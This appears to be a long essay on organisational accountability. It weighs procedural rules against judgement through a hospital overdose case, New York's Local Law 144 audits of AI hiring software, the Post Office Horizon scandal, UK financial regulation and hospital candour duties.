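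The list would also fail to distinguish the standing to ask what happened from the standing to blame. Suppose the ward manager skips the second check herself whenever she works a shift. As the nurse's manager, she may still ask him what happened, but many philosophers would say that she has lost her standing to blame him, because blaming him would be hypocritical. They often say something similar about people who were complicit in the wrong, such as a colleague who had urged the nurse to hurry and skip the check.

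The hospital would probably struggle to write a procedural rule about hypocrisy. It would have to decide how often the manager must have skipped the check for the rule to apply, and whether it matters if she has since stopped. Philosophers have not settled much of this either. *Standing and Accountability*, an essay that defends the concept of standing, reports that critics find those who use the concept "maddeningly unclear" about what standing is, and that no single account seems to fit all their uses of the word.

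### An ombudsman wins redress but cannot punish

The patient complains to an ombudsman, who investigates and publishes a finding that the hospital had too few staff on the ward. The ombudsman recommends an apology, compensation and separate shelves for the two strengths of the drug. The hospital does everything he recommends. He has no power to punish the hospital, and nobody else punishes it.

The rule is too strict in this case. Nobody imposed a penalty, so step 4 implies that nobody held the hospital to account, which seems wrong. The hospital cannot simply delete the step, because an executive who listened politely to the ombudsman and ignored him would then satisfy the rule. Bovens's looser wording, "may face consequences", allows that the ombudsman held the hospital to account, but it excludes very little if an awkward interview counts as a consequence.

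On Lindberg's view, a more exact fix is to require only that someone can penalise a refusal to explain. A lawyer can check this by reading the statute that set up the ombudsman's office. The fix works without reintroducing any term that needs judgement, so part of accountability can be written down as a rule.

### Could a longer rule succeed?

With all the repairs in place, the rule might read:

A forum is entitled to ask the actor for an account. The actor truthfully tells it everything relevant and answers its questions. Someone can penalise the actor for refusing to explain. The forum bases its judgement on the account, and any penalties are in proportion to each person's own fault.

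This is much closer to what people want from accountability, but it is no longer a procedural rule. Nobody can apply it without deciding who is entitled to ask, what is relevant and how much each person is at fault. The repaired version therefore requires roughly the same value judgements as the analysis built on Elstein and Hurka's pattern.

Four cases cannot prove that every procedural rule would fail. The shapelessness thesis would come close to proving it, but Väyrynen found no direct argument for that thesis. The evidence comes from the replacements considered so far. The hospital can replace "a fair judgement" with "a judgement with written reasons", or "someone entitled to ask" with a list of names, and each time it is easy to think of a case that meets the new requirement but misses its point. This is a good reason to expect the next replacement to fail in some cases, but it does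 not show that the replacement would fail often. In a single hospital where people already agree about who may ask and what is relevant, a detailed procedure might give the right answer nearly every time.

The hospital could also write a rule that the board decides what is relevant. This is a useful procedural rule, because an inspector can check that the board made a decision, but it only determines who judges what is relevant.

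Romzek has a different reason for doubting that accountability is "a puzzle or a formula to be solved". Officials usually answer to several forums that want different things. She recalls a city administrator who received an award from a professional association at lunch and lost his job at a city commission meeting that evening. He could not have worked out how to satisfy the commission from a rule that perfectly described what he owed the association.

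### Rules change what people do

Even a rule that fitted every past case could fail once someone enforced it. Suppose the hospital finds in its records that nurses who reported mistakes within 24 hours also gave the most candid reports. It makes 24 hours the rule and ties ward managers' bonuses to it. Soon every nurse reports on time, many by writing two lines at the end of a shift. The hospital was right that prompt reports had been the most candid, but the bonus gave people a reason to be prompt whether or not they were candid.

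This argument is about incentives, not the meaning of "accountable", and would apply equally to a rule about hand-washing.

In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) describe an "accountability trap", in which public officials who are measured more often get better at meeting the requirements without getting better at their jobs. They cite Michael Power's 1997 book on the "audit society", among other works, for the claim that too much accountability discourages public managers from trying anything new. They also mention studies of managers who subvert controls and of meetings that become rituals, where each side defends itself and nobody reflects.

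Some of the cost is simply time. Officials joke that they spend half their time explaining what they are going to do and the other half explaining why they have not done it. Bovens and colleagues suggest four signs that accountability has become an overload:

- It takes up an extraordinary amount of officials' time and energy.
- Its criteria contradict each other.
- Its standards go far beyond what good organisations of the same kind achieve.
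- Its standards tempt people to pursue the measure instead of the goal, or to subvert it.

They do not try to establish how common these problems are, and they warn that the opposite problem, too little accountability, has historically been the bigger worry. The officials who complain most have an obvious interest in answering fewer questions, although some independent scholars have come to agree with them.

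People can also change the standard that others judge them by. Before the first Gulf War, as Romzek tells it, General Norman Schwarzkopf worked hard to make Americans expect heavy casualties. When his troops won within days, he looked like a master tactician. A rule that compared results with expectations would have rewarded him for his pessimism as well as his tactics.

### New York's rule for hiring software

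New York City's Local Law 144 has amounted to a public trial of a procedural rule since it took effect in July 2023. The law applies to employers who use certain software to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the software.

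The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate, 0.4, divided by the men's, 0.5, which gives 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software produced a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing that number, though the employer might be breaking other laws. An inspector can therefore check compliance without judging whether the software treats anyone fairly.

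For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

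Nobody can tell whether most of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation.

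The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be sensible for an employer, since a bad ratio might help someone sue for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and it did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

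Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.8.

They also found that an audit could follow the rules and reveal very little. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If, more realistically, they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. Some auditors tested the software's results using randomly generated scores for applicants.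 An audit like that resembles the ward manager's false account, because it has the right form but contains no information about what happened.

Local Law 144 is therefore good evidence that people can satisfy a procedural rule without giving a useful account, but weaker evidence that the rule changed how employers behave. Unpublished audits suggest that some employers responded strategically, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply. But nobody knows whether hiring became fairer, because the law does not produce the information researchers would need to find out.

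### Was the problem the rule or the enforcement?

A defender of rules could say that New York's AI hiring law was never properly tested, because the city barely enforced it. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

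That helps explain why, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports, the department received very few complaints. An applicant also has little to complain about if she doesn't know software rejected her.

DLA Piper reports that the department had an enforcement workbook but did not use it, and that it did not consult the city's technology office. These omissions probably explain the gap between one problem and 17 better than the idea that even procedural rules take judgement to apply. More procedure would have helped here, and the department has agreed to adopt written policies for handling complaints.

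Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, and it has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale also reports that in October the department proposed a rule to stop firms from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. Tougher enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but an audit based on random scores would be no more informative unless the city also changed what an audit has to contain.

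The city has a similar difficulty with its own software. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit which noted that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The record could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just that they are using more tools.

### The case for rules

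The hospital still has good reason to keep its rules rather than trust people's judgement. The overdose happened because a nurse near the end of a double shift went ahead without the required second check when nobody was free to do it. A rule that allowed nurses to skip the check whenever they thought it safe would have relied on his judgement when it was least reliable. Following the strict rule will sometimes be wrong, for example when a patient will die before a second nurse can arrive. Its defenders can accept this, because they need only claim that nurses who always follow the rule will make fewer serious mistakes than nurses who decide for themselves when to follow it.

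Rules also let people know in advance what others will expect of them. A nurse can plan around a 24-hour deadline for reporting, but if he has to report "promptly", he may find out only afterwards what his manager meant. Many of the officials Bovens and colleagues describe object to unclear and ever-changing standards as well as to the number of forms.

Another reason for procedural rules is fairness between people. If the ward manager decides case by case which mistakes deserve a hearing, she may be gentler with the nurses she likes, perhaps without noticing. She has less room to do so if every overdose leads to a hearing. More powerful forums can be partial too. Romzek describes research in which voters gave the party they favoured credit for successes and absolved it of blame for failures. Anyone answering to such judges has good reason to want fixed charges, a right to reply and a limit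 on the penalty. These protections would not have guaranteed the scapegoated nurse a fair result, but a rule against deciding before the hearing would at least have given him grounds for an appeal.

Finally, rules are easy to check, even for outsiders. The students at Cornell could count audit reports without any legal powers or knowledge of statistics. If the law had told employers only to hire fairly, the students would have had nothing to count. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of 116 audits only because employers had published them.

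These arguments are strong, but they assume that whoever must follow the rule does not also control when it applies. Local Law 144 gave much of that control to employers. This left judgement with the people who had most reason to misuse it, and the law lost much of the predictability and equal treatment that rules are supposed to provide.

### What to write down and what to leave open

Procedural rules could fix many of the faults in New York's law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that they keep old audits available instead of overwriting them. An inspector could check both without taking a view on fairness. A hospital can also use rules to make sure that hearings take place, nobody judges a case they are involved in, records survive, and staff who refuse to explain themselves are penalised.

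Rules work less well for deciding whether an explanation is good enough or a result is fair. New York could require every impact ratio to reach 0.8, but Wright and colleagues warn that people find creative ways to pass when they are near a cut-off. An employer could choose whichever data produced a passing score, and software that barely passed could still discriminate.

Other states have combined rules with judgement in different ways. Since January 2026, according to National Law Review, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. An employer can meet the notice requirement by following a procedure, but someone has to assess the evidence to decide whether the effect is discriminatory. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices rather than audits.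 If someone brings a discrimination claim, evidence that the employer tested for bias can inform the judgement about the employer's conduct but does not replace it.

The hospital could likewise keep its 24-hour deadline for incident reports and also require a senior nurse from another ward to read each one and send back any that does not explain what happened. She would have to give her reasons in writing, and the nurse who filed the report could appeal. The hospital can check that she reads the reports and gives reasons, but she has to judge for herself whether a two-line report is enough.

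## What does accountability ask of people at each layer of an organisation?

What people can reasonably answer for depends on what they control and what they could have found out, and both change from one layer of an organisation to the next. A nurse who causes an overdose by taking the wrong box from a shelf can explain that mistake, but not why the hospital had nobody free to check his work. The board can explain the staffing budget, though its members have probably never seen the shelf.

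In *Filling empty vessels*, Nordberg describes the usual chain of accountability in a company. Leaders encourage the workforce to accept accountability for outcomes, the board holds the leaders to account, and shareholders hold the board to account. He complains that directors learn little from the word "accountability" about what to do, when, or for whom. Spelling out what each layer owes is one way to give them that guidance.

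### From the ward to the regulator

The nurse controls little beyond how he does the task in front of him. But he knows things that nobody above him can see, such as how often his colleagues skip the second check. He owes an account to the ward manager and to the patient. He also has to listen, for example when a patient says that today's injection looks different from yesterday's. If he treats his duty as a formality, he files an incident form that reads "human error, will take more care", and nobody learns about the shelf.

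The ward manager decides who works which shift, within a budget she did not set. She can see patterns that a single nurse would miss, such as three near misses with the same drug in a month. She answers to the executives for her ward, and she owes her staff an explanation of their working conditions, although few hospitals schedule a meeting for this. The executives learn about the ward mostly through her, so she can keep them ignorant without lying. If she treats the duty as a formality, she sends the nurse on a refresher course and closes the case.

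Executives control purchasing, pay and staffing levels, but they learn about the organisation mostly from summaries written by people whose careers depend on them. An executive therefore can't meet her duty just by honestly passing on what others told her. She has to seek out information herself, perhaps by asking the pharmacy how often nurses return the wrong box, and she has to make it safe for auditors and lawyers to bring her bad news. Her accountability is only formal if she signs an assurance based on a manager's assurance, which is itself based on a form that nobody read.

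The board can dismiss the executives and decide which risks the hospital will take, but it gets most of its papers from the people it is supposed to judge. Directors therefore need at least one source of information that the executives do not control, such as an auditor who reports straight to the board. If the board merely "notes" each paper, its minutes show that it met but not that it scrutinised the executives' work.

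Outside the hospital, regulators, courts, ministers and public inquiries can impose penalties, change the law or compel people to produce documents, but they usually get involved late. They also have to account for their own actions. Judges give reasons that a higher court can review, and ministers answer to parliament. An inspector who confirms only that every incident has a form is doing what New York's officials did with published audits.

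| Layer | Controls | Can know | Answers to | Must hear | Merely formal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | The task at hand | What actually happens | Manager, patient | Patients, colleagues | A form that blames "human error" |
| Middle management | Rotas, local practice | Patterns across cases | Executives, own staff | Staff with problems or doubts | Retraining one person and closing the case |
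| Executives | Money, systems, incentives | Summaries, plus whatever they go and look for | Board, regulator | Managers, auditors, lawyers | Signing an assurance without testing it |
| Board | Executives' jobs, budget, appetite for risk | Executives' papers, plus independent sources | Owners, regulator, public | Executives, auditors, whistleblowers | Noting a report |
| Outside forum | Penalties, laws, powers to obtain evidence | What the organisation discloses or has to hand over | Parliament, higher courts, public | The organisation and the people it harmed | Checking that documents exist |

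### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches under contract. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened. Courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence.

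A sub-postmaster controlled her counter but could not look inside the Horizon software. Her contract made her liable for losses caused by her own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated a shortfall on the screen as proof of one or the other. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. She could pay the money, ring a helpline, or declare that the cash balanced when it did not. The last option let her keep trading but exposed her to a charge of false accounting. Suspicion also spread to people with even less control. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard that the Post Office sometimes insisted on suspending a branch's assistants, and that postmasters might suspect relatives who helped out.

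This arrangement looked like accountability because it had a forum, questions and severe consequences. But the forum would not consider an account that blamed the computer. Postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived.

The Post Office's investigators decided which questions to ask. They could have checked a postmaster's story against the secure record of transactions that Fujitsu kept, but in many of the cases that the Court of Appeal reviewed in 2021, the Post Office had never obtained it. Gary Thomas, a former investigator, told the inquiry that his team had bonus objectives linked to recovering money. Williams has not yet said whether investigators behaved improperly, but he does explain why an innocent person might plead guilty. Prosecutors often charged theft and false accounting together, and a defence lawyer would have advised that admitting false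 accounting greatly reduced the risk of prison. Such a confession was therefore weak evidence that any money was missing.

Some Fujitsu employees discovered before Horizon's launch that it could produce false losses. The inquiry also found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the first version could make such errors. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The words "should have known" imply that a manager can fail in her duty by not asking.

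In 2013 the executives received a clear warning from Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office. He wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped prosecuting that autumn, but people already convicted did not receive Clarke's advice until 2020, during their appeals.

The board's trouble was largely that important information did not reach it. Susan Crichton, then the Post Office's most senior lawyer, told the inquiry that in July 2013 she waited outside a board meeting while the chief executive presented a paper in her place. Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, has said she did not see Clarke's advice at the time. In 2016 her successor, Tim Parker, received a critical review of the Post Office's handling of the complaints and, on legal advice, did not share it with the full board.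 The directors could not ask about documents they did not know existed, but they could have asked harder questions about why so many postmasters appeared to be stealing.

The government was the Post Office's only shareholder, but ministers treated it as a business at arm's length. When the campaigner Alan Bates asked for a meeting in 2010, the minister Ed Davey first replied that it would serve no useful purpose, though he met Bates later that year. Distance can be sensible, since few people want politicians to decide individual prosecutions, but it left postmasters with no one above the Post Office who would hear them except the members of parliament who took up their cases and, eventually, the courts.

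### The presumption that computers work

A legal rule made Horizon hard to challenge in court. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on a document it had produced. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this requirement became difficult to apply as computer evidence became more common. Parliament repealed it, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. A government consultation paper, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

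According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the repeal and then relied on the new legal position in its prosecutions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the party who must challenge the computer is often the one least familiar with it. To rebut the presumption, a postmaster would have needed evidence of bugs, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

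There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computers work properly. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* attributes to the Ministry of Justice the concern that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till was working. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both the old requirement to prove this and the presumption outdated. A modest fix would be to allow the presumption only for parties who have disclosed the system's known errors, because this would put the first duty on whoever can most easily meet it.

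### Who has answered for Horizon so far

In 2019 a High Court judge accepted the main claims of about 555 people who had sued the Post Office. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that most of their £58 million settlement went on legal fees. Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute in 2024.

The public inquiry has been a far more thorough forum than any of the criminal trials. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses in person. It cannot legally determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, so, like the ombudsman, it can expose and recommend but not punish. It must also give the people it intends to criticise a protection that many postmasters lacked, by warning them and considering their replies before it finishes its report. Only the volume on human impact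 and redress has appeared. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said that the other five would come out together and that he was still some months from finishing.

According to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, by November 2026 the police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Earlier in the year, police had said they needed 210 investigators to have files ready for a charging decision by late 2027 or early 2028, but they had 135. In May, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported a warning that the work could take up to five years longer without more staff. The Home Office has since added £8.5 million.

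Redress has moved faster. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts payments at about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, when 87% of the claims received had been settled. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* explains that claimants can generally accept a fixed sum, £75,000 if they were never convicted or £600,000 if their convictions were overturned, or ask for a full assessment. A fixed sum spares people from proving their losses again, but it also means nobody examines what happened to them.

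The Post Office has handled many of these claims itself, and Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that the inquiry criticised the organisation's "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" towards making offers. The Post Office's current chair, Nigel Railton, has been more direct than his predecessors. In a Post Office statement (2025), he apologised and said that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". Yet in June 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had challenged the Post Office for opposing appeals over Capture, an earlier computer system. That month, a committee of MPs also urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

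A formal duty can require little. The inquiry's first recommendation, for example, was that the government reply in writing to its recommendations. DBT's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepts this and correctly adds that publishing the response has fulfilled it. The more demanding recommendations need a different kind of check, and the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) now links to a public dashboard on them.

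### Senior managers and reasonable steps

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to show which executive had been in charge of what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is meant to prevent this. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Firms must certify every year that certain other staff are fit for their roles, and basic conduct rules apply to most employees.

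If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against a senior manager by showing that she was responsible for the area where the breach happened and did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. To judge which steps were reasonable, the regulator considers, among other things, what the manager knew or ought to have known and whether she supervised work she had delegated.

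Parliament originally meant to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the idea before the regime began. The contrast with Horizon is uncomfortable, because a postmaster had to find evidence against a computer she could not examine, while a senior banker with access to the firm's records, and usually to good lawyers, does not have to prove that she acted properly. Still, leaving the burden of proof with financial regulators is defensible, because they have strong powers to obtain documents.

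Carlos Abarca's case suggests what the test can do. He was chief information officer at TSB, a British bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank's supplier was ready. A comparable duty at the Post Office would have given a regulator grounds to ask which executive had tested Fujitsu's assurances, and how.

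Evidence about the regime's general effect is weaker. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Enforcement cases have been rare, which could mean that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden on firms.

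### Candour in English hospitals

The statutory duty of candour came into force for NHS hospitals in England in 2014, after an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital. It applies when an unintended or unexpected incident causes a patient harm above a certain threshold. The overdose would qualify because the patient needed an unplanned move to intensive care. The hospital would have to tell her about the overdose as soon as reasonably practicable, give her a true account of the facts it knew, explain what further enquiries it would make, and apologise. It would then have to put this in writing.

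The duty falls on the organisation, although nurses and doctors have a separate professional duty to be honest with patients. It makes sense for the organisation to hold this duty because the nurse should not have to explain the staffing budget at the bedside. But this arrangement also lets a manager comply badly, by sending a prompt letter that expresses regret for the "medication event" without mentioning the double shift.

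Penalties have been small. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court ordered University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust to pay about £12,500, mostly in costs, for failing to be open with the family of a woman who died after a procedure. When the health department asked for evidence about the duty in 2024, only a minority of respondents thought providers complied with it properly. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample, but complaints from both patients and staff were numerous enough to take seriously.

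Better data come from the University of Michigan's health system, which began admitting errors and offering compensation in 2001, although no law required it to. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline. But the study is evidence against the fear that hospitals that admit mistakes will be overwhelmed by lawsuits.

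### Just culture on the flight deck and the ward

A hospital can be truthful about an error only if its staff tell the truth first, and they are less likely to do so if every error ends in discipline. A "just culture" is meant to protect staff who make honest mistakes without excusing recklessness. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in 1997, and a European aviation regulation adopted it in 2014. Under the regulation, organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but they do not have to tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations.

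Many hospitals follow the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, who distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. A manager should console someone who made an error, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who knowingly ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk. Taking the wrong box looks like an error, but going ahead without the second check is harder to classify. James Reason used a "substitution test", in which the manager considers whether another person with the same training might have done the same in those circumstances. If most nurses on that ward would have, disciplining this one will not make the next patient safer.

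The categories leave room for judgement, so it matters who applies them. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. The ward manager is poorly placed to decide, because calling the missed check reckless would draw attention away from her rota.

Protection from punishment seems to make people report more. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free from punishment, the country's air navigation service received 980 reports in a year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from protection. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer. Hospitals have found it harder to reassure staff. In the American government's 2018 collection of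 hospital safety surveys, non-punitive response to error had the lowest score of the 12 areas measured, with 47% of answers positive on average.

### When the duties pull apart

Even well-written duties can conflict. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers have too many cases for the time they have, and their goals are too vague to settle what to do, so they invent shortcuts that become the policy the public experiences. Lipsky thought that agencies could hardly hold them to account for the quality of their decisions through supervision from above. If managers count closed cases, workers close more cases but don't necessarily make better decisions.

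The nurse faced this kind of choice over the second check. He could wait and give the patient her drug late, or go ahead and break a rule. The ward manager owes him guidance, in advance, on which to do when nobody is free to make the check. If she keeps the rule but relies on nurses to ignore it, she benefits from the shortcut while they take the blame.

Organisations as a whole can face the same trouble. In 2005 Jonathan Koppell distinguished five things people mean when they call an organisation accountable: it reveals facts, faces consequences, does what its masters want, follows the rules, or meets the needs of those it serves. He studied ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, and diagnosed "multiple accountabilities disorder". An organisation that tries to be accountable in all five senses may switch between them and satisfy nobody. The Post Office may instead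 have favoured one demand over another. It had to answer to a government that wanted it to cost less, which gave it a reason to recover shortfalls, while postmasters wanted it to explain them.

Friedrich and Finer disagreed about what individual officials should answer to. Friedrich argued in 1940 that modern policy had become too technical for parliaments to supervise in detail, so officials had to answer to the standards of fellow experts and to public feeling as well as to their superiors. Finer replied in 1941 that being accountable to someone else for something is a different kind of responsibility from having an inward sense of moral obligation. He thought that officials who relied on the inward sense would end up deciding for themselves what the public needed, however sincere they were.

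The Horizon case supports part of each position. Friedrich was right that outsiders may be unable to judge technical work, since no minister could have found a bug in the software. Finer could point out that the experts who knew about the bugs did not correct the false picture, and that their inward sense of duty was no substitute for someone with the power to demand answers. A workable compromise is to leave decisions with those authorised to make them, but to require experts to disclose what they know, to an outside forum if their superiors suppress it. An engineer who distrusted Horizon would then have no right to switch it off for that reason, but she would have a duty to correct a court that was relying on a false account of it.

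In a 1991 article, the British accounting scholar John Roberts argued that hierarchical accountability, which works through targets and figures, makes people see themselves as solitary and constantly ranked. He argued that talking face to face with people of roughly equal power makes them more aware of how they depend on each other. Many postmasters testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon. Each dealt with the figures on their screen alone until they began comparing notes, and in 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

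Roberts did not think conversation could replace hierarchy, since a board cannot talk with every nurse. Friendly colleagues can also cover for each other. But the nurse would probably mention the shelf to another nurse long before he reported it on a form, and a good manager makes sure she hears about it.

### Does this only produce more paperwork?

A critic could accept all of these duties but object to writing them down for five layers. People at each layer will want evidence that they did their part, so one overdose will produce an incident form, a manager's review, an executive assurance and a board paper. They will also protect themselves. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, David Studdert and colleagues found that 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Managers with personal duties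 might similarly refuse sensible risks or copy in a lawyer on every decision.

The survey relied on what doctors said about themselves during a crisis over insurance costs, but the danger is real, and its size depends on what people have to answer for. In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and which cares about how they reached the decision. People who learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a decision tend to defend it. An executive has a reason to test the supplier's claims if she expects the board to ask how she tested them, but if she expects to lose her job after any failure, she has a reason to hide it.

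Layered duties could also reduce paperwork if people at each layer answered only for what they control. The nurse would report the problem with the shelf once, and the ward manager would add what she had done about it instead of rewriting his report. The executives would explain why they did or did not buy different packaging. Anyone who proposed another form would have to name who would read it and what decision it could change.

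The critic is right that more documents would not have saved the postmasters. Clarke's advice in 2013 and the review Parker received in 2016 had already described serious problems. A short rule requiring whoever received such a document to show it to every director would have helped the Post Office more, as would directors who were prepared to ask about it.

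## What would the layers have to understand in common?

Everyone in a hospital, from the nurse to the chair of the board, could learn Bovens's definition of accountability and still disagree about almost every incident, because they would have to decide for themselves what needs explaining, to whom and how fully. McDowell's outsider could learn the definition too, so knowing it is not enough to understand the concept.

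People in different layers can share an understanding of accountability without sharing a whole moral outlook. They first need some clear cases. Everyone should agree that a nurse who reports giving a patient an overdose has behaved accountably, and that a ward manager who falsely claims to have phoned a staffing agency has not. New staff probably learn more from a few real incidents like these than from a definition.

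They also need to agree on what accounts are for. A nurse who thinks the hospital collects incident reports to find someone to punish will write a different report from one who thinks it wants to move the boxes. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of workplace research, describes a field experiment at an advertising agency. When employees had to answer for their predictions, the accounting and research staff gave more weight to research, but the creative staff gave it less. Presumably both groups wanted to give a good account of themselves but had different ideas of what that involved.

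The layers have to agree about who may question whom, both up and down the organisation. The nurse and his ward manager both know that she may question him about the overdose. But if he thinks he may question her about the rota and she thinks this is insolence, they don't yet share an understanding of accountability.

Finally, the layers need a common way to argue about hard cases, such as whether it was reasonable to go ahead without a second check when the patient was in pain. They can disagree about the verdict as long as they agree on which considerations count, who decides and how to appeal. The philosopher Garrath Williams (2006), in *'Infrastructures of Responsibility'*, gives the example of a committee member who accepts the committee as the place to make the decision, has a right to argue her view there, and has a duty to respect the outcome even if she loses.

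Garrath Williams thinks that institutions work through limited and often provisional agreements of this kind. He argues that shared values matter less than people suppose, because even people who agree about ends can disagree about means. In his view, trust comes mainly from the experience of cooperating successfully and fairly. If he is right, a hospital should care more about what happened the last time someone reported a mistake than about whether its staff endorse the same statement of values.

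### A policy that everyone knows and nobody relies on

Suppose the hospital announces that it will not discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly and in full. The nurse, the ward manager and the director of nursing, who is an executive, have all read the announcement. Each is willing to honour the policy if the others do.

| Layer | Is willing to | Provided that | But so far |
|---|---|---|---|
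| Nurse | Report everything, including the missed check | The ward manager protects him | He has never seen her protect anyone |
| Ward manager | Protect him, and report that the rota left nobody free | The director does not hold it against her ward | She has seen the director rank wards by their number of incidents |
| Director of nursing | Pay for more staff, and protect whoever reported | Staff report candidly | She has received only two-line reports |

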